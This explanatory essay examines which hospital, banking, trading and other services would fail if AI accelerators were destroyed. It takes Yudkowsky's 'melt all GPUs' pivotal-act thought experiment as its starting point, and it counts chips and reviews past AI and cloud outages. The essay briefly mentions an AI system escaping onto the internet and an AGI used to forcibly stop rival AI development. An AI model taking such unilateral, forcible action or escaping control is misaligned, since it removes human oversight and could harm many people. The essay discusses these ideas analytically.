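# What would fail if AI accelerators were destroyed but other computers survived

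## The question and where it comes from

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that speeds up the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical models behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current artificial intelligence. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first built to draw pictures on screens. If every AI accelerator in the world were destroyed and all other chips still worked, some hospital, weather, banking, media and factory services would stop. Others would run more slowly or give worse results, and a great many would carry on as before. The question is which services would fall into each group.

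Destroying only AI accelerators would have different effects from destroying all computers, because most of the computing that keeps people alive and paid runs on ordinary processors. Water pumps, power-line relays, bank ledgers and car engines would fail if every chip did, but they don't need accelerators, and many of them were computerised decades before anyone trained a neural network on a GPU. Computers were already in wide use when accelerators arrived, so a service that uses accelerators today may still have an older method to go back to. That fallback isn't guaranteed, because staff forget methods they stop practising. GPUs also do plenty of work unrelated to AI. Some medical scanners, for instance, use a graphics card to help turn raw measurements into a picture a doctor can read.

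### The chips involved

The central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose processor that runs operating systems, databases and most ordinary software on machines such as office desktops. A CPU is good at long chains of varied steps in which each step depends on the one before. Payroll software, for example, looks up an employee, checks the tax code, picks the matching rule and then calculates the deduction.

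A GPU does many simple calculations at the same time. In a gaming PC, it calculates the colours of millions of pixels, and it can work on thousands at once because one pixel's colour usually doesn't depend on another's. Neural networks need the same sort of work, since most of their arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications to fill in a million entries, and no entry depends on any other. Simulations of air, water and molecules often split into parallel pieces too, so scientists also use GPUs.

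The term "AI accelerator" covers both GPUs and chips that do little besides neural-network arithmetic. Most people use accelerators remotely, through the data-centre servers that run chatbots. Nvidia's H100, a GPU designed for such servers, cost around $30,000 in mid-2025.

A washing machine contains a microcontroller, a small, cheap computer on one chip that runs a fixed task. It reads the water level and switches the valves and the motor. Microcontrollers do similar jobs in medical pumps, cars and electrical relays.

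The last kind, the system on a chip, is used in smartphones. It is one piece of silicon that holds a CPU, usually a GPU and often an AI accelerator. Phones are an awkward case for the opening supposition because nobody can remove the accelerator and leave the CPU.

A CPU can carry out any calculation that a GPU can, but it takes longer. People arguing over restrictions on AI chips have estimated that CPUs are anywhere from about twenty to thousands of times slower for AI work, depending on which chips they compare. The first effect of losing the world's GPUs would therefore be slower computing. Some jobs, such as forecasting tomorrow's storm, are useful only if they finish in time.

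### "Melt all GPUs"

The scenario comes from an argument about how to prevent an AI catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, has long argued that if anyone used present methods to build AI much smarter than people, it would kill everyone. On 5 September 2021, he debated the problem with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, in a chat channel that MIRI had set up. In the published transcript, they discuss how hard it is to get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, a task called alignment.

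Yudkowsky expected that once somebody could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, and scale it up to dangerous levels, only a few groups would have it for the first three months to two years, at best. After that, too many groups would hold code that would destroy the world if someone turned up its intelligence. One of the early groups would therefore have to stop the others. He could see no way for people to do this unaided (if there were one, he said, they could do it now), so the group would have to use its AGI. It should then pick the task that is easiest to make safe. He called such a task a pivotal act, and his example was tiny self-replicating machines that would operate in the open air and do nothing except melt all GPUs.

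In this debate, a pivotal act is a single action that stops others from building dangerous AI. The formal definition is broader but also more demanding. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, an online post, quotes it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The post's writer first heard people discuss the phrase in 2020, saw it spread quickly after MIRI released the 2021 conversations, and suspects that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. A large effect is not enough to meet that definition. In an online discussion in November 2021, one participant proposed a nuclear strike on every semiconductor fab (chip factory). Yudkowsky replied that this would be big but not pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the fabs, or better algorithms would let the old GPU servers run AGI. The participant was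 unpersuaded, arguing that for anyone who expects disaster within two years, ten more years to work on alignment would be very valuable.

Yudkowsky calls melting GPUs unrealistic and has never offered it as a plan. He says the machines would have to navigate the complicated open world, and making an AI system do that safely would take "tons and tons of alignment work". He told Ngo that he had a different, easier act in mind, but did not name it.

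He keeps the example because it shows roughly how powerful a pivotal act would have to be and how far outside the Overton window (the range of politically acceptable ideas) any such act would lie. It also lets him tell anyone who is outraged that he does not intend to do it. He later called the example a mild overestimate of the power required. He said it had to be one, because if nothing weaker would do, melting the GPUs would be the right plan and he could no longer disown it. One reader asked whether this disclaimer had ever reassured anyone worried, since by his own account the act he left unnamed was just as extreme. Another reader said it reassured him because the indirection marked the conversation as theoretical.

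Yudkowsky also uses the example as a test. When someone presents a new method for alignment, he asks how it would make a system safe if that system were strong enough to shut down every GPU in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding methods fail this test. In all of these uses, the example only has to indicate a level of power, so he doesn't need to work out how losing the GPUs would affect everybody else, including hospitals.

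### What the example takes for granted

The slogan covers more than the target Yudkowsky described when he spelled it out. In the November discussion he said that an act would count as pivotal if nanomachines could "melt all the GPU farms" and prevent anyone from building new systems with "more than 1 networked GPU". A GPU farm is a large installation where many GPUs work together, for example to train a big AI model. An attack on farms would spare a gaming PC with one graphics card or a hospital scanner with a card inside it, but an attack on all GPUs would disable the graphics in both. Yudkowsky used the slogan and the narrower phrase in the same discussion as if they were interchangeable. They nearly are for AI development, but the two attacks would affect a radiology department very differently.

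His version also included enforcement. The machines would stay in place and stop people from assembling new clusters, so AGI development would remain suspended until someone chose to lift the ban. A single loss of chips would be milder in the long run because factories would go on making new ones, but the immediate effect would be the same. Services that need accelerators would have none.

In the same exchange Yudkowsky imagined nanomachines that could search the whole Earth for GPU farms and melt them while "not damaging any humans or vital infrastructure". He included this condition as one of the things a well-aligned system would have to get right in a hypothetical he himself labelled unreasonable, not as a prediction that it would be easy. The condition covers damage the machines might do while finding and melting GPUs, but not the effects of losing the GPUs. A machine could melt a GPU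 without scorching the rack around it, and a service that relied on that GPU would still go down. If vital infrastructure runs partly on GPU farms, even the most careful tool would damage that infrastructure by destroying them. Whether it does run on them is a factual question that he didn't need to settle for the thought experiment.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics make a similar assumption. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues against any AI company planning to shut down its rivals by force, whether with nanotechnology aimed at GPUs or with drones carrying small electromagnetic-pulse charges, which overload electronic circuits. He writes that such a company would frighten its competitors into racing harder and would struggle to keep its own staff's trust. He also argues that having alarming new capabilities doesn't mean a company must act alone, since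 it could demonstrate them to influential outsiders and help them regulate.

Yet Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses that people could deploy quickly and widely, for an emergency in which an AI system has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. His reason is that "hardware-specific interventions" are much nicer than attacks with "big splash effects" such as explosives. That reason holds only if the intervention spares other hardware, and an electromagnetic pulse that ruins a GPU may well ruin the CPU on the same circuit board.

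### From thought experiment to targets

Yudkowsky's public proposals have since moved to ordinary means. His 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for shutting down all large GPU clusters and capping the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. He wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported the article's enforcement proposal under the headline *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. An airstrike needs no new technology, and it does not distinguish AI accelerators from the other equipment in a building.

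In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the book's companion website, suggests making it illegal for a person to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. It says that "something would be lost" and describes the loss as a few people hampered in interesting projects. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, the commentary on the site's draft treaty, discusses a different threshold of 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. It says the effect on hobbyists and consumers would be small because very few individuals own that many.

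That expectation is reasonable for a treaty. Under a monitoring scheme, the owner of a large cluster can keep using it for permitted work while inspectors watch, so a hospital or weather office need not lose the computing it rents. Destroying the chips would end even the permitted work done on them. A low estimate of the cost of registering and monitoring the world's AI chips therefore gives no grounds for thinking that losing them would do little harm.

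The second cost is no longer only hypothetical. Writers on AI policy now discuss how one government might sabotage or slow another country's AI projects. Iranian news agencies quoted in *Will any data center be attacked* reported that in April 2026 a US-Israeli strike on Sharif University of Technology in Tehran damaged a data centre that supported Iran's national AI platform and thousands of other services.

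How much would fail after a loss of accelerators depends on what hardware each service runs on and what it can fall back on. It depends just as much on whether a strike can destroy accelerators without destroying other chips nearby. A hospital that runs its patient records system on CPUs could still have every record available after a perfectly selective strike, but it could lose them all if the strike burned down the server room.

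## Which chips count as AI accelerators

Destroying every AI accelerator could mean destroying only the roughly 20 million chips in data centres, or also several billion in phones, laptops and cars. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a hundred commercial accelerators. The smallest use less than a watt and detect a spoken "wake word", while the largest are data-centre systems that draw several kilowatts. The losses to a hospital or bank would depend on which of these were destroyed, so it helps to separate four cases.

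### Four cases of loss

A narrow loss destroys only the accelerators in data centres, meaning the GPUs and similar chips that cloud companies, AI developers and supercomputer centres put in their servers. They include the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for neural networks. Chatbots would stop working, along with anything else that runs on rented GPUs. Gaming PCs and hospital scanners would keep their graphics cards, though either might rely on a remote server that had lost its GPUs.

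A middle loss also destroys every other accelerator that is a separate chip. Most of these are graphics cards in desktop PCs and workstations. Others include the separate GPUs in gaming laptops, the cards in medical scanners, and the small AI chips that some cameras have alongside their main processor.

A wide loss also covers accelerators that share a chip with a CPU. Such chips include the systems on a chip in smartphones and the main processors of most PCs, tablets, games consoles and smart televisions.

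A total loss destroys every chip, including plain CPUs and microcontrollers.

### How many chips each loss destroys

Nobody has a direct count of the world's accelerators, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. Its estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. The January 2026 figures total about 20.7 million chips by late 2025, including about 9.5 million designed by Nvidia and about 5.7 million by Google. That total includes 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but Amazon has since disclosed a total of 1.4 million, which Epoch AI (2026) uses in a later account of its methods. With Amazon's figure, the overall total is about 19.6 million.

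That figure counts deliveries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that it includes some chips still waiting to be installed and doesn't subtract those that owners have retired. Most of Epoch's uncertainty ranges extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The stock has also grown since 2025.

Epoch AI separately estimates that companies had bought about 20 million "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million were operating. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so the match with the number of chips is a coincidence. Nvidia's newer B200 chip counts as about two and a half H100s, and a Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of one.

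The best source on graphics cards is Jon Peddie, whose market-research firm specialises in graphics chips. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, estimates that 12.5 million cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026 and forecasts that 193 million will be in use in 2030. Four years of shipments at the 2026 rate would total 200 million, so a reasonable guess is that about that many are in use today. This excludes separate GPUs in laptops.

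Built-in GPUs are much more common. Peddie (2026), in *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, reports shipments of 70.3 million PC GPUs of all kinds and 57.6 million PC CPUs in the first quarter of 2026. The GPUs outnumber the CPUs because some PCs have both a built-in GPU and a separate one. He forecasts 3 billion PC GPUs in use in 2029, which seems high. TechSpot (2026) reports shipments of 75.5 million in the second quarter, so the industry is selling about 290 million a year. Reaching 3 billion would take ten years of sales at that rate, and many ten-year-old PCs are no longer in use.

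The figure for phones is more certain. TechInsights' *Narrative* forecast that 4.7 billion smartphones would be in use in 2025. According to 9to5Mac, another research firm, Counterpoint, found that Samsung had more than a billion active devices and about a fifth of the phones in use. That would put the world total at around five billion.

Microcontrollers are so cheap and widespread that one year's sales are easiest to estimate. heise online's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders* cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that manufacturers took in $22.1 billion from them in 2025. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast an average price of $1.01 for the same year. Dividing the revenue by the price gives roughly 22 billion chips. The two firms may define the market differently, so this is only a rough estimate. Since microcontrollers often stay in service for years,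 the number in use must be several times larger.

| Kind of chip | Number | Basis | Smallest loss that destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre accelerators | About 20 million delivered by late 2025 | Estimate, summed from Epoch AI and corrected for Amazon | Narrow |
| Separate graphics cards | About 200 million in use | Rough estimate from shipments and a forecast by Peddie | Middle |
| PC GPUs, built-in and separate | 3 billion in use in 2029 | Forecast by Peddie, probably high | Wide, for the built-in ones |
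| Smartphones | 4.7 billion in use in 2025 | Forecast by TechInsights | Wide |
| Microcontrollers | About 22 billion shipped in 2025 | Rough estimate from revenue in heise online and a price from TechInsights | Total, for most |

### What a computer can do without its GPU

To show a picture, a computer first calculates the colour of every pixel and stores the colours in memory. A circuit called a display controller then reads that memory, typically 60 times a second, and sends the colours to the screen. The GPU normally calculates the colours, but a CPU can do this instead.

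An ordinary full-HD screen has about 2.07 million pixels, so redrawing it 60 times a second means computing about 124 million pixel colours a second. A modern CPU can draw text, web pages and office software, because each pixel needs little work and most of the picture stays the same between frames. Windows and Linux both include software for drawing on the CPU. In a realistic 3D game, each pixel may need hundreds or thousands of steps, so the picture would update very slowly on a CPU.

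The display controller is harder to do without. On a graphics card, it is normally part of the GPU chip, and the monitor sockets are on the card too. If the card fails, the CPU can still calculate a picture but may have no way to send it to the monitor.

Many desktop PCs can still drive a monitor because their CPU includes a small GPU and a display controller. The owner can move the monitor cable to a socket on the motherboard, restart and keep working, though without demanding games or 3D design. A PC without a built-in GPU may fail to start, or it may run with a blank screen while other computers read its files over the network.

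A middle loss would leave most PCs untouched, because they have no separate GPU. Peddie expects 12% of PCs to have one over the next five years. His shipment figures suggest a higher share, with about one graphics card sold for every five PC processors in early 2026.

Servers depend on screens even less, because staff manage them over a network. If all eight GPUs in a server fail, its operating system keeps running on the CPU, and staff can log in and copy the data to another machine. Programs that need the GPUs stop with an error, and staff can restart them only with a version that runs on a CPU.

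Phones would do worst. If only the GPU part of a phone's chip failed, the CPU could in principle keep running and the radio could stay connected to the network. But the operating system normally uses the GPU to assemble the screen image, and a phone has no second GPU to switch to. Most phones would probably freeze or restart repeatedly until someone supplied software that drew the screen with the CPU.

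In practice it would be very hard to destroy only the built-in GPU, although the CPU can work without it. Intel sells some desktop processors, with an F in the model name, in which it has disabled the built-in GPU, and they run normally with a separate graphics card. Physical damage would be hard to confine to the GPU because the two parts lie millimetres apart on the same piece of silicon and share connections to memory. Silicon melts at about 1,400°C and conducts heat well, while most processors can't run much above 100°C, so anything hot enough to melt the GPU would ruin the CPU as well. Chip laboratories can cut individual wires with a focused beam of ions, but only on one opened chip at a time.

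Some newer PC processors put the CPU and GPU on separate pieces of silicon inside one package. A wide loss should still include these processors, since the pieces are almost touching and no repair shop can replace one of them.

### Borderline chips

Most chips are easy to classify by whether they have circuits designed specifically for graphics or neural networks, and whether those circuits share a package with a CPU. A few chips don't clearly fit these criteria and require a judgment call.

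AMD's MI300A combines a CPU and GPU in one package. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes it as designed more for scientific computing than for AI. AMD supplied about 44,500 of them for El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Epoch AI includes about 114,000 MI300As in its AI chip sales figures, but Reuther and colleagues leave the chip off their list, though they include the closely related MI300X, which has no CPU.

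It makes more sense to include the MI300A in a narrow loss than to save it for a wide one, even though its CPU and GPU share a package. AMD sells it as a data-centre accelerator, and the GPU provides most of its computing power. Its CPU would be destroyed too, and El Capitan's computing nodes have no other processors to run simulations on, so the machine would stop altogether.

Nvidia's combined boards have a different layout. On one common design, a CPU called Grace sits next to two GPUs, each in its own package. By definition, a narrow loss destroys the GPUs and spares the CPU, which is a full server processor and can run an operating system by itself. In practice, a fire on the board could easily destroy all three chips.

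Server CPUs with matrix units are the hardest to classify. Since 2023, most of Intel's main server processors have had circuits in each core for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which Intel added to speed up AI. These circuits are part of the CPU, so they survive a narrow or middle loss. A wide loss destroys the whole CPU, which disables many of the newer servers that run websites and databases. Servers from before 2023 are more likely to survive.

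A wide loss destroys a server's main processor if it has a distinct unit for speeding up neural networks, even a small one. Reuther and colleagues don't list these CPUs as accelerators, and companies buy them mostly for ordinary work. But people also buy office laptops mostly for ordinary work, and a wide loss destroys those because of a built-in GPU, so sparing the server would be inconsistent. Many other CPUs have only a few instructions that speed up neural networks using their ordinary arithmetic circuits. These CPUs don't count, because including them would mean that a wide loss destroyed almost every modern CPU and differed less from a total loss.

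By that rule, a wide loss would also destroy the processors in IBM's recent mainframes, the large computers that many banks use to process payments and some use to check them for fraud. IBM began putting an AI unit on the same silicon as the mainframe's CPU in 2022. It has also developed a separate AI card, Spyre, which Reuther and colleagues do list. A narrow loss would destroy a Spyre card in a bank's data centre but leave the mainframe running.

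Nvidia's Jetson modules, which engineers build into robots and drones, would survive a middle loss but not a wide one. Although they are separate modules sold for AI, each is a complete small computer, with CPU and GPU on one piece of silicon. In a wide loss, a robot that runs on a Jetson would lose its main computer. Microcontrollers in its motors may still work, but they would get no instructions on where to move. Tesla's self-driving computer also belongs in the wide loss, because its main chips combine a CPU with AI circuits.

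A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits the buyer can rearrange by loading a configuration file. One FPGA may process radio signals while an identical one runs a neural network. Reuther and colleagues say they no longer cover FPGAs because other surveys do so in depth, although one Intel model is still on their list. Classifying FPGAs by current use would be awkward, because loading a new file could turn a chip into an accelerator. If they are classified by design instead, ordinary FPGAs survive everything except a total loss. Some newer models have built-in AI circuits, and those count as accelerators whatever their owners use them for.

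Chips that only compress video are easier to classify. They have no circuits for graphics or neural networks, so only a total loss would destroy them. But many GPUs also contain a video encoder, which would be lost with the GPU. A narrow loss could therefore affect two streaming companies doing the same work quite differently, depending on which hardware they had bought.

### What a wide loss would leave

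A wide loss would disable most of the world's phones and PCs, even for uses that have nothing to do with AI, such as spreadsheets. Some desktop CPUs have no built-in GPU and would survive, but their owners would lose their graphics cards and need another way to run a display.

Most microcontrollers would keep working because they have neither a GPU nor an AI unit. In *Microcontrollers Enter a New Growth Cycle as the Market Targets US$34 Billion*, Yole Group expects at least 10% of microcontrollers to have AI capability by 2028. Some of those may run AI using software or extra instructions, without a dedicated unit that would count as an accelerator. Microcontrollers already in service are older and less likely to have such a unit.

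The share at risk is rising, though. Texas Instruments is adding a small neural-network unit to its entire microcontroller range, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *TI expands Microcontroller Portfolio and Software Ecosystem to Enable Edge AI*. A wide loss would destroy such a chip even if it only controlled a fan.

Many machines contain chips of both kinds. A washing machine with a colour touch screen may use a system on a chip for the screen and a microcontroller for the motor. If a wide loss destroyed the system on a chip, the microcontroller would still work, but the owner might have no way to choose a programme.

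## How a service depends on a chip, and what past outages show

A service has a hard dependence on a chip if losing the chip stops the service, because nothing else can do the work in time. If the service carries on but is slower, costs more or gives worse results, the dependence is soft. The fallback is whatever takes over the work, which may be an older method, spare hardware or people doing the job by hand.

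Suppose a packing house uses cameras and a GPU to find bruised apples on a conveyor belt. If the GPU fails, workers can slow the belt and pick out the bruised apples by eye, so the dependence is soft. If the owner has laid off those workers and can't hire others before the fruit spoils, the dependence is hard, although the chip and the software are the same.

### Control and advice

The GPU in the packing house controls part of the process. Its output fires the air jets that blow bruised apples off the belt, so the jets stop firing if it fails. Another GPU, in the office, might predict which orchard will ripen first, but its output is only advice for the manager. If that GPU fails, the manager can still decide where to send the pickers, perhaps by walking round the orchards.

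Losing a chip that controls a machine usually does more harm than losing one that advises people, because a moving machine can't wait for a person to decide. But some controlling chips have a simple fallback. The packing house could switch off the jets and sell all the fruit for juice. A chip that only gives advice can also be essential, if people couldn't handle the same volume of work. A company that uses an AI model to pick out the urgent emails from the 50,000 it gets each day may not have enough staff to read them all.

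### Dependence that appears late

Many services would work normally on the first day but run into trouble weeks or months later. An email provider might run its spam filter on CPUs but use GPUs every week to retrain it on new examples. Without the GPUs, the filter would keep working but miss more and more spam as spammers changed their wording.

Stocks of replacement chips can also run out. If only data-centre accelerators were destroyed, their operators would bid for every new chip, and a design office might be unable to replace its workstations' graphics cards as they wore out.

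Manual fallbacks depend on staff, who get tired and eventually leave. Six people may manage to do a machine's work for a weekend but not for a year. If a company hasn't used the manual method for a decade, the people who knew it may have retired.

### Shared causes and failures that spread

Two services can fail together because of a shared cause or because one brings down the other. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at overlapping times, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

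Anthropic, the maker of Claude, may have been one of them. It had signed a deal to rent all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Anthropic blamed its outage on an infrastructure problem, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that it hadn't said whether the problem was in Memphis. If it was, the Claude and Grok outages had a shared cause.

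OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's trouble on a routing error. Some users suspected that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but nobody has confirmed that the failure spread this way. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several providers, is a clearer case of a failure spreading. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says Cursor's makers traced its problems to Claude and Grok.

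A second provider is a good fallback when the first has a fault of its own, but it's useless if the same cause disables both. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. Destroying every accelerator would be an extreme case, because a company's main AI provider and its backup would lose their chips at once.

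How far the trouble then spread would depend partly on how much spare time and capacity the affected systems had. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "tight coupling" for systems whose parts depend on one another with little of either. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which are programs that act on their own. Jackson worries about agents misbehaving, but tight coupling would also spread the effects of losing them. A packing house that keeps two days of sorted apples in cold storage can continue supplying a supermarket for two days after losing its GPU.

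### Whether a CPU can do the work in time

The most obvious fallback for a lost accelerator is an ordinary CPU server. It has to be fast enough, and there have to be enough of them. Let *t* be the time that one job takes on the accelerator, and let *k* be the number of times longer it takes on a CPU server. If the job has a deadline *D*, the server is fast enough when

*k·t ≤ D*.

If *n* jobs arrive in each period of length *D* and *c* servers are free, there are enough servers when

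*n·k·t ≤ c·D*.

The left side is the total server time the jobs need, and the right side is the server time the free servers can supply before the deadline.

In an invented example, a mapping company has to label 1,000 aerial photographs every ten minutes. Each photograph takes 2 seconds on an accelerator and 20 times as long, or 40 seconds, on a CPU server. One photograph can still be labelled well within the deadline, but the whole batch needs 40,000 seconds of server time. Each server can supply 600 seconds, so the company needs about 67 spare servers to replace four accelerators. The table shows how the number of servers changes with *k*.

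| *k* (invented values) | Time per photograph on a CPU server | Free servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 seconds | 17 |
| 20 | 40 seconds | 67 |
| 100 | 200 seconds | 334 |
| 300 | 600 seconds | 1,000 |
| 600 | 1,200 seconds | No number is enough |

In the last row every photograph misses its deadline however many servers the company rents, unless programmers can split one photograph among several machines.

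The company needs software that runs on CPUs and enough memory to hold the model. It would be looking for those 67 servers on the same day as everyone else who had lost accelerators, so *c* could be much smaller than in a normal week.

Measured values of *k* vary widely. In *Challenging GPU Dominance*, Zhang and Huang (2025) ran a small language model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on an iPhone 15 Pro. The phone's CPU was faster than its GPU, producing 17 tokens (words or parts of words) a second compared with 12.8, which makes *k* about 0.75.

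DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, is at the other end of the range. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, published a design for a $6,000 computer that used two server CPUs and could run the model at 6 to 8 tokens a second. The same month, Nvidia reported up to 3,872 tokens a second from a server with eight of its H200 GPUs. Comparing the two machines gives a *k* of about 550.

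That comparison exaggerates the GPUs' advantage. Nvidia's figure is a manufacturer's maximum for many users at once, while Carrigan's machine was serving one user. A server has to read billions of parameters from memory for each token, but one read can serve several users. The eight GPUs can read their memory about 40 times as fast as the two CPUs can read theirs, so 40 is a reasonable low estimate of *k* for this model.

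A hosted AI model of this size fails the test in both ways. Carrigan's machine would take about 71 seconds to write a 500-token answer, too long for someone who will wait half a minute. An AI agent that writes 50,000 tokens while fixing a program would need about two hours on the same machine.

Even users willing to wait would face a shortage of servers. A GPU server that lost its GPUs could be used as a CPU server, since its CPUs would be mostly idle. But replacing the work of one busy eight-GPU server would take at least 40 CPU servers, so a provider relying on these machines could do at most about a fortieth of its former work.

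The provider could stretch its CPU capacity by switching to a smaller model. One with a few billion parameters could probably answer within half a minute on the same CPUs, and the answer might be good enough for simple questions. People who use a hosted model to summarise emails may therefore have a soft dependence on accelerators, while those who use the same provider's best model to write complicated software have a hard one.

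### What happened when only AI was unavailable

Share trading offers some of the best evidence because exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied US trading volume during ChatGPT outages. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, they found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. They also searched the news to check that no other services had failed at the same times.

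Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level during ChatGPT outages. The marked decline came only about half an hour after ChatGPT failed, and it was larger for companies that had just released news. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to help interpret information rather than to place orders. For comparison, Chong cites earlier research in which a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers reduced share turnover by 3% to 7% on its first full day. But the ChatGPT sample was only eight outages, and the researchers couldn't see who was using ChatGPT or what for.

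Other studies have found effects on investors' trades and returns. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which small investors' trades began to follow AI readings of company information after ChatGPT's release, and stopped following them during outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) uses 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024 to argue that AI makes small investors trade alike and so adds to market-wide risk. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) finds that hedge funds using generative AI earned 3% to 5% a year more than other funds after adjusting for risk, and uses ChatGPT outages to help show that AI was the reason.

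Programmers in Italy had a longer interruption in 2023. At the end of March, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with users in other countries. The two groups published new versions of their software at similar rates before the ban. Italian output fell by around half in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered.

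Later estimates are much smaller. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) finds no significant overall effect, and notes that programmers could get round the ban at once and that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban, and explains that people evading the ban would make the measured effect too small. The 8.7% figure is more believable than the earlier estimate of a half, which rests on two days of an activity that most programmers do only occasionally. It probably still understates the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

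*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and finds that autonomous coding agents, added to earlier AI tools, increase commits (saved changes to code) by 180%. The increase is only 50% for projects and about 30% for releases. If losing the tools simply reversed these gains, commits would fall by 64% and releases by 23%. Users would feel the drop in releases, but only after a delay, because programs already in use don't need the assistant that helped write them.

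Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, tested that difference directly on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs compete to profit from price gaps between exchanges. The blockchain records both new trading programs and the trades that existing ones make. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of normal (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%), and two days later it was 66%. The total over four days was about 15% lower than usual, so the programmers seem to have made up only some of the lost work.

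Trading bots that were already running were barely affected. During outages at any of the 17 AI companies Wu tracked, the number of trades exploiting price gaps was 99% of normal. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and a successful bot decides within milliseconds, while a call to a hosted model takes several seconds. A hosted model is therefore too slow to control this kind of trading, though it can help write the software that does.

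However, Wu also found that liquidations, in which a bot repays part of a risky loan in exchange for discounted collateral, fell during outages to between a quarter and a half of the expected number in most comparisons. Wu doesn't explain this. It may be chance, since liquidations come in bursts when prices move, but it means the results don't clearly show that no live trading was affected.

The effect on office work is harder to measure. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study with follow-up interviews, found gaps in how knowledge workers did their work during four days without language models. A study this short shows little about what a company would do after months without them.

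### What happened when ordinary computing failed

Failures of general computing have done more visible damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The computers crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

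Researchers at the University of California San Diego used internet scans from before, during and after the failure to look for hospital services that had disappeared. They found disruptions at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 US hospitals they could observe. They identified 239 of the 1,098 failed services as directly involved in patient care. The true count could be higher or lower, because the scans miss equipment that isn't visible from the internet, and the researchers inferred the cause from the timing without confirming it with each hospital. CrowdStrike rejected their conclusions.

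The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, on 20 October 2025 began with a database in northern Virginia. Two automated programs that maintained the database's internet address interfered with each other and left the record blank, so other software couldn't find the database. Engineers fixed this in less than three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers, which relied on the same database, had built up a huge backlog. Customers had difficulty starting servers for much of the day, although most servers already running kept going.

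The outage-tracking site Downdetector received about 17 million user reports that day, roughly 50 times the 340,000-plus it received about ChatGPT on 3 September 2026. The comparison is crude because the 17 million reports covered thousands of companies that used AWS, while the ChatGPT reports covered only one product.

South Korea's outage was closer to a physical loss of chips. On 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon. The fire and the emergency shutdown took 709 government systems offline, including online postal banking and identity services. Most were still down two weeks later. The fire also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that were not backed up elsewhere.

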